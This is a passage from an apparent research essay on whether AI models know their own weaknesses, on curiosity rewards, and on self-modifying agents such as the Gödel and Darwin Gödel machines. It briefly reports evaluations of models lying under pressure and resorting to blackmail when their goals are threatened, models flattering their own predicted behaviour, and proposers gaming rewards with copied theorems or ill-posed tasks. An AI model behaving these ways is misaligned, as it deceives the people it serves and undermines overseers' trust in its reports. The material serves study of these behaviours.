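In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know such tendencies. They used twelve model configurations from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without written reasoning before the answer.

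Nine evaluations measured what the models actually did. They covered:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- misuse of tools under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up correct answers when a user objects
- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules as its customer-service agent
- handing a customer over to a human in the same job
- lying under pressure
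- harmful acts, such as blackmail, when an agent's goals are under threat

Each evaluation had several conditions. In the evaluation where the user objected to correct answers, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned them in that subject. The model then predicted these rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measurements. A correlation of +1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means none.

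A positive correlation alone would not show self-knowledge, because a model could predict its own rates by knowing how AI systems usually behave. The researchers therefore asked the same questions about capable AI agents in general, and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's rates. If the tested model has self-knowledge, its answers about itself should be more accurate than either of these. They also gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, the tested model's past results and had it make the predictions.

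| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Predictions from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (their answers about themselves) |
| The model's past results | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (their answers about themselves) |

When the models had only a description, their accounts of themselves were almost useless. Showing them the test questions raised the result to +0.24, but the controls cast doubt on reading this as modest self-knowledge. Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well (the small difference is within the margin of error), and other models' answers worked better. Each model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (+0.25 against +0.27).

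The one clear effect of mentioning the model itself was to make the answers more flattering. Where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models working from a description predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on exam questions. An agent that used such predictions to choose what to practise would tend to underestimate how much practice it needed.

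The frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the margin of error leaves room for a small improvement. After the researchers adjusted for the average behaviour of other models, predictions made from the exact questions still had a small correlation (+0.12) with the model's own behaviour. This doesn't establish self-knowledge, because a model could produce the same correlation by reading the questions better than the others did.

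### Why the exam results say little about self-knowledge

The exam evaluation is the closest of the nine to premise 2, because it concerns which subjects a model is weak in. It also offered the least opportunity to detect self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation between conditions was specific to one model. This share is 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between a model's results and the average of other models' results, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows.

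For exam accuracy the share was about 4%, which corresponds to an *r* about 98% as high as *c*. The models mostly did worst in the same subjects, so a model could describe its own weak subjects almost perfectly by describing those of AI models in general. A model's failure to beat general knowledge here is therefore almost no evidence about whether it knows itself.

The models also described their general abilities poorly. Their self-descriptions correlated only +0.06 with their accuracy by subject, while the average of other models' scores correlated +0.83 with it. When the models were shown the exact questions, the correlation for their self-assessments rose to +0.43. Other models' results would therefore be a much better guide to an agent's weak subjects than its own self-assessment.

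On breaking the airline's rules, by contrast, the model-specific share was about 97%. The correlation was +0.11 for self-prediction and −0.09 for the question about AI agents in general, a difference in the direction expected from self-knowledge. But it was higher still, at +0.24, for other models' answers about themselves. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because each correlation rested on only seven conditions and the models saw just the opening of a long conversation.

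The 4% also applies to whole exam subjects. The geometry agent's weakness, skipping cases, is narrower than a subject and can occur in several. Individual models may differ more in specific weaknesses like this one than in whole subjects. The two models that Kadavath's team compared had the same size and design, yet one correctly answered 650 trivia questions that the other didn't, and the other correctly answered 826 that the first didn't.

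### What training can add

Training can produce accurate self-reports that general knowledge doesn't explain. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, for example between condominiums for one character and refrigerators for another. Each option had five attributes, such as a condominium's floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for every attribute and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training examples contained the choices but never the weights.

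The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (the smaller model) with the weights the models actually used. The models could not have guessed the answers from common sense, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and reports from the original models barely correlated with these weights. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

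This training also helped the models report preferences that no one had trained into them. In GPT-4o, the correlation between reported and actual preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense can help a model guess ordinary preferences. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect at all. Learning to make the choices might also have taught them to give matching descriptions without inspecting how they choose.

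In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to train models directly to know their own limits, without outside labels. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges the feasibility of each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so a split of six to two gives a reward of 0.75. Over up to 30 rounds of training, the consistency of judgements rose from 33.6% to 43.1% in a small Llama model and from 39.2% to 48.3% in a small Qwen model. The paper's headline gain of 28% is the relative increase for Llama.

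However, the training rewards a model for giving consistent judgements, whether or not they are correct. A model that wrongly judges a task feasible eight times out of eight gets the full reward, and the training never requires it to attempt the task. The models also began to invent very easy or very hard tasks on which it was easy to be consistent, and the researchers had to filter these out. Scores on an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions did rise, from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama, so the training improved more than consistency. But whether a question can be answered often depends on the question rather than the model, so a model can learn to recognise unanswerable questions without learning the limits of its own abilities.

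An alternative is to train a model on measurements of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on their measured tendency to lean towards "yes" when asked about their own behaviour. All four became much better at predicting this tendency. But the training also changed the tendency, slightly in Gemma and a lot in Llama, so the tuned Llama partly described how it had behaved before the training. Teaching the models to predict single answers, as Binder's team had, didn't produce broader self-knowledge. Llama's accuracy on single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour only went from +0.18 to +0.19.

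The researchers' tentative explanation is that when a model processes a question, its activations contain information about the answer it is about to give, and training can teach it to report that information. The model's weights determine how often it gives way to users across hundreds of conversations, but that rate may not be represented in any one set of activations. If it isn't, training can only teach the model the rate as a fact about itself, which may go out of date.

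A system that modifies itself faces this problem repeatedly. Suppose the geometry agent learns that it skips cases in 40% of problems and adds the instruction to list all configurations. If the instruction works, the 40% figure is out of date, and the agent has to measure the new rate.

### Three ways to find a gap

Premise 2 is that a system's observations of its own reasoning and abilities show it where it fails. Testing is the most dependable way to find those failures, and it requires no introspection. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, a model given its past results predicted its own results less well than Claude Sonnet 4 did from the same record, so the useful information came from the record and not from any special access the model had to itself. But testing needs a way to mark the answers, and it is imprecise on small samples. With 20 questions per subject, as in the exam evaluation,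 a model whose true accuracy is 70% will often score from 60% to 80%. Finding a narrow weakness takes many more questions, or a good guess about where to look.

A system can use general knowledge of which tasks are hard for AI models to guess, with very little effort, what it can and cannot do. This works best for broad subjects, where models have similar strengths and weaknesses, but it would miss a fault that one agent introduced by modifying itself.

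The best evidence for self-knowledge in the strict sense comes from individual questions, where confidence and familiarity carry some information about the particular model. Without an answer key, an agent could record its confidence on thousands of problems and practise the kinds it was least sure about. There is much weaker evidence that a system can examine its abilities in general and identify what is missing, as premise 2 suggests.

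Confidence is also least useful for mistakes that the agent makes confidently. If the agent always draws one figure, it may give 50 degrees a 95% chance of being the complete answer and so never add the problem to its practice list. Sampling many answers might help if one of them included 130. Otherwise the agent will learn of its mistake only from something outside it, such as the answer key.

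## Curiosity: choosing what to learn next

Premise 3 is that a system that has found its weaknesses directs its learning to the places where it fails. Researchers often build systems that use curiosity to choose what to learn. In machine learning, curiosity is a reward that a system computes for itself when it learns something or meets something new, separate from any reward for completing a task. Psychologists had described such a drive for decades, but Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, argued that the existing theories were too imprecise to program and sometimes inconsistent. They proposed a formal classification of the possible rewards.

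### Error, novelty and progress

Suppose the geometry agent can practise any of three tasks. One is guessing coin tosses, where it is wrong half the time and always will be. Another is adding two-digit numbers, which it has mastered. The last is a set of angle problems, where its error rate has recently fallen from 0.40 to 0.30. Write *E*₀ for the error rate some time ago and *E*₁ for the error rate now. The main curiosity rewards are then:

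- Prediction error: *E*₁, so the agent seeks out whatever it currently gets wrong.
- Novelty: a number that shrinks as a situation becomes familiar, commonly 1/√*n* after *n* encounters.
- Learning progress: *E*₀ − *E*₁, the amount by which the error has fallen.

If the agent has tried each task 400 times, the rewards are as follows.

| Task | *E*₀ | *E*₁ | Prediction error | Novelty | Learning progress |
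|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing coin tosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Adding numbers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Angle problems | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will guess coin tosses forever, because practice never reduces its error. A reward for novelty doesn't distinguish coin tosses from angle problems if the agent counts tasks. If it counts outcomes, the coin is more rewarding, since ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways and rarely repeat. Only a reward for learning progress leads the agent to choose the angle problems, and only while it is still improving at them.

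Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of how an environment reacts. An earlier design by Schmidhuber rewarded a controller whenever its world model, the part that predicts what will happen next, made a mistake. The model learned from its mistakes, so the reward in any one place ran out and the controller grew "bored" and moved on. But where events were random, the mistakes never stopped, so the controller kept returning to those events.

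The 1991 paper therefore adds a second predictor, which estimates how reliable the world model is in each situation, and rewards the controller for *changes* in that reliability. The controller tries to maximise the sum of these future changes, with later ones counting for less, so it can learn to cross a dull area to reach an instructive one. Schmidhuber tested this in a simulated world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random. The model's errors on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the controller explored at random.

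### The noisy television

Prediction error remained popular because it is easy to compute. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tried to fix it by changing what the agent predicts. Their video-game agent learned to identify which action it had taken from the views before and after the action. The features that help it do so describe things the agent can affect. By predicting only those features, the agent can ignore irrelevant movement, such as leaves blowing in the wind.

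This does not help when the agent itself causes the randomness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could never predict the next picture, so changing channels kept earning it curiosity rewards. The television made the agent much slower to learn to reach the goal of the maze, although longer runs sometimes succeeded. This is the same trap as the coin, and an accurate measure of learning progress would avoid it because the agent's predictions never improve.

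### How much self-monitoring each reward needs

To measure novelty, an agent only needs to count what it has encountered, and does not need to know anything about its own ability. To measure prediction error, it only needs a running record of its recent mistakes. To measure learning progress, it needs records from two different times on the same kind of task.

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a flaw in some earlier systems, which compared a robot's latest errors with those just before, whatever it had been doing. By that measure, an agent that switched from guessing coin tosses to adding numbers would see its error drop from 0.50 to 0.02. It would receive a reward of 0.48, nearly five times the reward for the angle problems, without learning anything. Oudeyer and colleagues had their robot compare its errors only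 across similar situations. On a baby's play mat, it first spent its time on things that were easy to learn, then moved to harder ones, and it avoided situations where it could learn nothing.

Measuring progress also takes many attempts. If the agent estimates *E*₀ and *E*₁ from 25 coin guesses each, luck alone produces an apparent improvement of 0.10 or more about a quarter of the time. With 400 guesses for each estimate, this happens less than 1% of the time. That many attempts is practical for an agent with three tasks, but one with 25,000 possible goals would need 10 million attempts for a single round of estimates. A goal that the agent has never achieved also shows no progress, so the agent can't tell it apart from the coin until the first success.

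### Predicting one's own progress

An agent with many goals can instead use its results on some goals to predict its progress on similar ones it has hardly tried. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model of 248 million weights to do this in Little-Zoo, a text game about picking up objects and growing plants and animals. Each goal is an instruction with a starting scene. The main experiment used 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible because the scene lacked something necessary, such as water for a plant. Another 16% asked the agent to pick something up, 3.2% to grow a plant and 0.7% to grow a herbivore. Only 0.1% asked it to grow a carnivore, so an agent that chose goals at random would rarely attempt one.

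MAGELLAN works in four steps:

1. A second copy of the language model reads a goal *g* and outputs *C*(*g*), the probability that the agent will achieve it.
2. This copy keeps training on the agent's recent successes and failures. Since it represents similar goals in similar ways, one result also changes its predictions for related goals.
3. The system saves older versions of the copy and estimates progress as the size of the difference between the new *C*(*g*) and the old one. A drop counts as much as a rise, so goals that the agent is forgetting also get more practice.
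4. The agent picks goals in proportion to their estimated progress. It also picks some at random, at first all of them and eventually 20%, which gives it a chance to discover goals it has never achieved.

Over 500,000 games, repeated with eight random seeds, MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made goal categories to reach 90% success on every type of possible goal. Choosing goals uniformly at random failed to reach this level, as did tracking progress separately for each goal. A version that was given the four categories, with all the impossible goals in a fifth, learned even faster. On goals the agent had not trained on, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the version with human-made categories. The error was much larger for goals involving carnivores (0.30) than for picking things up (0.01).

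This is the clearest evidence that an agent's predictions of its own progress can guide its learning well. But it doesn't show introspection, because the copy that makes the predictions learns from the agent's results, not its activations. The designers chose the goals, and the game determined whether the agent had achieved them. Gaven and colleagues did not include a fixed curriculum from picking up objects to plants and then animals, and they tested new goals only within the same game.

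### Systems that invent their own tasks

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, chose its own tasks by using GPT-4, which its designers told to propose tasks that would lead to as many different discoveries as possible. This instruction is a novelty reward written in English. GPT-4 based its proposals on the agent's surroundings, possessions and past results. It also wrote the programs that carried out each task and judged from the state of the game whether they had worked. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's choices with a random order of tasks, the agent discovered 93% fewer kinds of item. A curriculum written by hand also did worse than GPT-4's choices, but the comparison was only within Minecraft, which GPT-4 had read a great deal about. Voyager could reuse its programs in a new Minecraft world, but that is a weaker test of generalisation than a different domain.

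Voyager never updated its model's weights. By contrast, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on programming puzzles that the model set itself. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The model first invents a puzzle as proposer, then tries to work out one of the parts from the others as solver. Running the program in Python determines the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key. People chose the types of puzzle, but the model could write almost any program.

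The proposer's reward for a puzzle is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. The reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as maximising learning progress, but 1 − *s* is the solver's current error rate. It ranks the three tasks in the earlier example just as prediction error does, with the coin first. The researchers wrote a filter that blocks the obvious version of this problem by running each program twice and discarding it if the outputs differ.

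Other difficulty rewards have the same weakness. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) considers 1 − 2|*s* − 0.5|, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the solver's success rate *s* is 0.5, so a task of guessing coin tosses would earn the full reward. Proposers trained on this reward alone often write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that only appear difficult. To prevent this, the paper's method checks the quality of each task before giving the reward.

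Absolute Zero still raised the average maths test score of a general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 27.5% to 38.4%. A version specialised in coding improved from 23.9% to 39.1%. The puzzles did not come from maths tests, although some of the programs the model invented involved maths, such as calculating the area of a triangle.

But most of this improvement did not depend on learning which puzzles to set. The general-purpose model's combined score for coding and maths rose from 39.8% to 46.8% with the full method, and to 45.4% when the researchers trained only the solver, so 5.6 of the 7 points came without training the proposer. In maths alone, training the proposer made a difference of 2.4 points. Showing the proposer earlier puzzles and asking for something different mattered more to the combined score, which fell to 43.8% without this.

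Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on a fixed set of puzzles, so the nearest comparison is with models that other teams trained on human-written problems. The results depend on the starting model. Starting from the coding model, Absolute Zero reached a combined score of 50.4%, against 44.3% for the best of the others. Starting from the general-purpose model, it scored 46.8%, below the 48.6% of a model trained on 57,000 human-written maths problems. With Llama 3.1 8B, it also scored slightly lower than a model trained on human-written problems, at 19.2% against 20.5%. The training methods differed too, so these figures do not isolate the effect of letting a model choose its own tasks.

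### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

A solver can learn very different things from two equally hard puzzles. The most direct way to check how useful new puzzles are is to train a copy of the solver on them and see whether it improves. SOAR, another 2026 method, does this, but the training runs take a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement without doing the training.

The estimate uses gradients, which describe how a small training step on a task would change each of the model's weights. The researchers compute the gradient *g* for a new puzzle and the gradient *g*ref for a set of reference problems that represent what they want the solver to learn. A training step of small size η on the new puzzle would reduce the error on the reference problems by about η times the inner product of *g* and *g*ref. This reduction is the predicted learning progress. Because the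 inner product grows with the size of *g*, CompassPlay instead rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

The researchers used Absolute Zero's programming puzzles and a coding model with 7 billion weights. Their reference set was 32 human-written maths problems, which neither the proposer nor the solver saw during training. They also trained one model whose proposer received no reward.

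| Proposer's reward | Coding tests | Maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero (three runs) | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient comparison (three runs) | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The difficulty reward did no better on maths than no reward, which casts doubt on the 2.4-point benefit in the original Absolute Zero experiment. Each comparison used only one run without the reward, so neither is conclusive. CompassPlay's advantage over the difficulty reward is fairly consistent in coding but less certain in maths, because the CompassPlay runs varied by more than the advantage. CompassPlay also takes longer. When both methods had used 69 hours of processor time, it led by 1 point in coding and 0.7 in maths.

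The maths gain does not count as transfer either. The solver never practised the maths problems, but they guided the choice of puzzles throughout. The experiment supports the claim that a curriculum aimed at a known target, in this case one supplied by people, can work better than one based on difficulty.

A second experiment removed the outside target. The proposer had to invent theorems based on one the solver had already proved, and the proof checker Lean verified the answers. The reference gradient now came from the solver's own proof of the original theorem. The proposer soon learned to return the same theorem, often with only the names changed. By the 75th round, 96% of its usable proposals were near-copies.

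The copying nearly disappeared when the reward was multiplied by a measure of how different the new theorem was. With this change, the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% less processor time. Rewarding difference alone did worse than rewarding difficulty. These were single runs, but they show how a system can score well on a measure of its own progress without learning anything useful, and that novelty helps here only when combined with another reward.

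### Choosing what to study again

An agent can also choose what to read. In *From Knowledge Access to Source Learning*, Fu, Xia and colleagues (2026) built SourceLearn for agents that repeatedly return to the same material, such as a set of government documents or the code of a software project. The agent's language model stays frozen, and the agent keeps what it learns as written notes.

After a first reading, the agent goes back through the material to look for what its notes don't explain. It then chooses up to 20 further investigations, each meant to understand one topic better or connect two topics. For each, it writes a question, rereads the relevant passages and revises its notes if the material supports the change. In a later stage, it attempts practice tasks with known answers and uses its failures to find more gaps.

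The complete system did best in 13 of 15 combinations of model and test. With GPT-5.6-Luna, its average lead over ordinary document search was 14.3 points. Self-directed study contributed only a small part of this. On questions about material that the practice tasks did not cover, accuracy was 62.9% with ordinary search, 69.6% with the notes from the first reading, 72.2% after self-directed study and 75.0% after the practice tasks. On software questions about material that the practice tasks did cover, self-directed study lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 66.2%, and the practice tasks then raised it to 72.9%.

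More study did not reliably help either. Fu and colleagues ran the self-directed stage four times on each of two document collections. On one, accuracy started at 73.3% and was 75.0%, 80.0%, 75.0% and 73.3% after the successive runs, while the agent kept finding supposed gaps and adding notes. Each collection had 60 questions, so the first gain was only one more correct answer.

People chose the material and told the agent what kinds of thing were worth noting. The material served as the check on the notes, and the answers to the practice tasks came with the tests. An agent without the self-directed stage did worse overall, which suggests the extra study is useful. But Fu and colleagues did not compare self-directed study with the same amount of rereading in a fixed or random order, so the benefit may come from studying more rather than from choosing well. Every test also concerned material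 the agent had studied, so the results don't show whether the benefit extends to other domains.

### When nothing outside checks the answers

All these systems rely on feedback from a game, Python, a proof checker or a text. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, still count such systems as self-improving, provided the loop runs without continuous human help. But needing feedback limits what curiosity can achieve by itself, because a learner can only follow its progress if it can measure its errors.

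*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes the difficulty in subjects where no program can mark the answer. The proposer cannot reliably estimate how hard a task will be for the solver, so its tasks may swing between trivial and impossible. It also tends to produce tidy tasks similar to those in its training data, and too few that are rare but demanding. A model that is better at judging answers than producing them could supply some of the missing feedback, but its judgements may have the same blind spots as its answers.

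If the geometry agent lost its answer key, it would record an error rate near zero on circle problems. Whether it used prediction error or learning progress to choose what to learn next, it would then treat circle problems as already mastered, like adding two-digit numbers. If it wrote its own problems, it would probably write mostly problems with a single figure and get them right.

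## How a system changes its own reasoning

Premise 4 is that a system can change its own methods once it knows where it fails. Suppose the geometry agent still has its answer key and has worked out that it misses the second configuration when a problem has more than one. It could save a reminder, write a program that looks for other figures, retrain on such problems, or change how it learns from its mistakes.

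### Four levels of change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improving agents by whether they change the model's weights or its scaffold. It describes weight changes as slower but more stable, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse. Text and code behave differently within the scaffold, and the learning rule should be treated as a separate level because changing it affects all later learning.

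| What changes | What the geometry agent might do | How long the change lasts | How to undo it | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompts | Save an instruction to list every configuration | Until someone deletes the text, though the model may ignore it | Delete the text | How the model uses abilities it already has |
| Scaffold code | Add a program that tries point C on each arc | Until the next edit, even with a new model | Restore the old code | Tools, the order of steps, the number of attempts, how the agent edits itself |
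| Weights | Train on solved problems with several configurations | Through every later conversation | Reload the old weights, which also removes any later training | Any of the model's abilities, including unrelated ones |
| Learning rule | Change how strongly each mistake alters the weights | Through all later learning | Restore the old rule, though lessons learned under the new one remain | Everything the agent learns afterwards |

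The levels overlap. For example, an instruction about how to review failures is text, but it also works as a learning rule because it determines what the agent learns from each failure.

Programs that edit themselves are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules of thumb as code that it could modify, recombine and test. It could produce changes by itself, but according to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove rules that were not helping.

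### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave a mathematical answer to that problem: a system should rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and three further components:

- **A description of itself.** A set of axioms states how the hardware works, what the initial program is, and what the designers know about the environment. The program can contain its own description without an infinite regress, as Kleene's theorem allows.
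- **A utility function.** This is usually the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. Computing takes time that could have earned reward, so the function also counts the cost of searching for proofs.
- **A proof searcher.** This part of the program looks for rewrites and for proofs that they would help.

The machine then changes itself in four steps:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which can propose a rewrite and build a proof about it.
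2. These programs can add only axioms, valid inferences and observed facts about the machine's memory, so a faulty step can never enter a proof.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof has reached a "target theorem", which states that switching to the rewrite has higher utility than carrying on.
4. If it has, and the time the theorem refers to has not yet passed, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

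The target theorem has the form

*u*(*s* with switch = 1, *Env*) > *u*(*s* with switch = 0, *Env*)

Here *u* is the utility function, *s* is the machine's entire state at a given time, and *Env* is the state of the environment. The switch is a single bit. If it is 1, the machine runs the rewrite now, and if it is 0, the machine keeps its present program, which continues searching for other rewrites.

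The right-hand side therefore includes the value of everything the search might still find. Suppose the geometry agent were such a machine, and its present solver would give 1,000 further correct answers if it never changed. A rewrite would raise this to 1,100 but delete the proof searcher. If a better rewrite is likely to turn up, so that the agent can expect 1,150 by continuing to search, the inequality is false and the agent doesn't make the rewrite yet. A system that compared the rewrite only with its present solver would have accepted it.

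By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if a Gödel machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it carries out is better than waiting for its proof searcher to produce an alternative. This holds only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and initial searcher. The machine may not find the best possible program, and if its axioms misdescribe the environment, it could prove that a harmful change is useful.

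The proof also covers how the rewrite affects later rewrites, because the utility function takes in the machine's whole remaining lifetime. The machine therefore doesn't need a separate component to improve its improver, or another to improve that component.

This machine can observe itself far more directly than a language model can. One of its instructions turns the current contents of part of its memory into a theorem, for example that four particular bits were 1001 at a certain time. Some parts of memory cannot be read this way. The pointer that marks which instruction is running changes while the machine tries to read it, though the machine can sometimes deduce its value from the code.

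### Why nobody has built one

Finding the proofs would take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives shorter proof-writing programs a larger share of its time. If each instruction comes from a set of 10, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Even if that program needed only 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search would take roughly 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. The searcher still counts as optimal in the technical sense, because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could replace it with a faster searcher, but would first have to find a proof that the replacement was worthwhile.

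Some such proofs could be short. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, the machine only has to show that the change would save more time over the machine's lifetime than it takes to make, without calculating either utility. But few changes to a language-model agent are so simple. The axioms would have to describe how billions of weights respond to a new prompt, and which tasks people will give the agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, conclude that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. Their example is a new testing tool, which sounds useful but may confuse an agent if the tool was tuned for a different setup.

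Other limits remain however much computing power the machine has. A consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove every true statement about arithmetic, so the machine must miss some real improvements. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show for their own self-improving programs that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. Löb's theorem also limits how far such a formal system can prove that its own proofs are sound. Schmidhuber replies that results about all possible programs matter little to a machine with a limited life, and that humans cannot do much without a proof either. The second reply is unconvincing because people often adopt unproved improvements by trying them out.

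### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible Gödel machine was out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived. The systems that followed dropped the Gödel machine's requirement to prove that a change is beneficial before making it. Instead, they make a change, run the new version on a set of tasks, and check its score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent. It consists of a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced and repeats five steps:

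1. **Select a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random. Higher-scoring agents are more likely to be chosen, and so are agents with fewer offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Diagnose its failures.** The parent analyses logs of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes a feature to add.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and implements it in a copy of its own code. The result is a new agent.
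4. **Test the new agent.** It first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt up to 200 in total.
5. **Store it.** The system keeps any agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

In one run, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix problems in real Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a different model (o3-mini) attempted the tasks, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench scores are low because the model dates from 2024, so the gains are more informative than the final scores.

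The agents made changes that a human engineer might have made. They learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to replace specific text instead of rewriting the whole file. They also added a step that made several attempts at a task and used another model to choose the best one. A step like this can raise a score without making any single attempt better, but it uses more computing.

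Progress depended on both letting improved agents make the edits and keeping an archive of earlier versions. When the original agent made all the edits, progress slowed after the early rounds. When the system kept only the latest version, one bad edit made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

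The Polyglot results also show a weakness of choosing agents by test score. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. When a system tests many agents on a few tasks and picks the highest scorer, it selects partly for luck and for features that suit those tasks. This probably explains some of the gap between the best agent's two scores.

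The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its language model, which stays frozen, or the human-designed procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that the procedure for turning logs and code into an editing instruction is also handcrafted and fixed. Their own design removes that restriction. The Darwin Gödel Machine can still get better at improving itself as it gets better at coding, because it improves itself by editing its own code. This assumes that an agent that is good at fixing other people's software will also be good at redesigning itself.

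### The best agent and the best ancestor

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption. They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term from biology, and define the agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)], taken over every agent *a*′ in the clade of *a*

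*U* is an agent's score on the tasks, and E is the average over the ways the search might go. The scores used to choose parents were only weak evidence of how well the agents' best descendants would do. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for a similar system called SICA. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27, respectively.

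Nobody can observe the true CMP during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

estimated CMP = tests passed by the clade ÷ tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its two children pass 27 and 24. Agent B passes 24, but its children pass 33 and 36. A is the better parent if we compare the agents' own scores (50% against 40%), but B is better if we compare their clades, which include each agent and its descendants. B's clade passes 93 of 180 tests (52%), while A's passes 81 (45%).

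To choose which clade to expand, the system draws a plausible success rate at random for each one, given the results so far, and picks the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still has a chance of being expanded even if its estimate is lower. The system decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one again, so it wastes fewer tests on agents that are clearly failing.

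This estimate correlated with the success of the best descendants at 0.78 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant to avoid predicting a result from itself. The correlations give more weight to agents whose estimates rest on more tests. Without the weighting, the advantage over SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine is much smaller on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41) but larger on Polyglot.

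The evidence that choosing parents better produced better agents is weaker. All three systems started from the same agent and had 800 test attempts. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40%, and the best agents solved 50% (SICA), 53.3% (Darwin) and 56.7% (Huxley). Darwin's best agent solved 32 tasks and Huxley's solved 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Huxley used less than half the processor time of Darwin, though part of that reduction came from running edits and tests in parallel.

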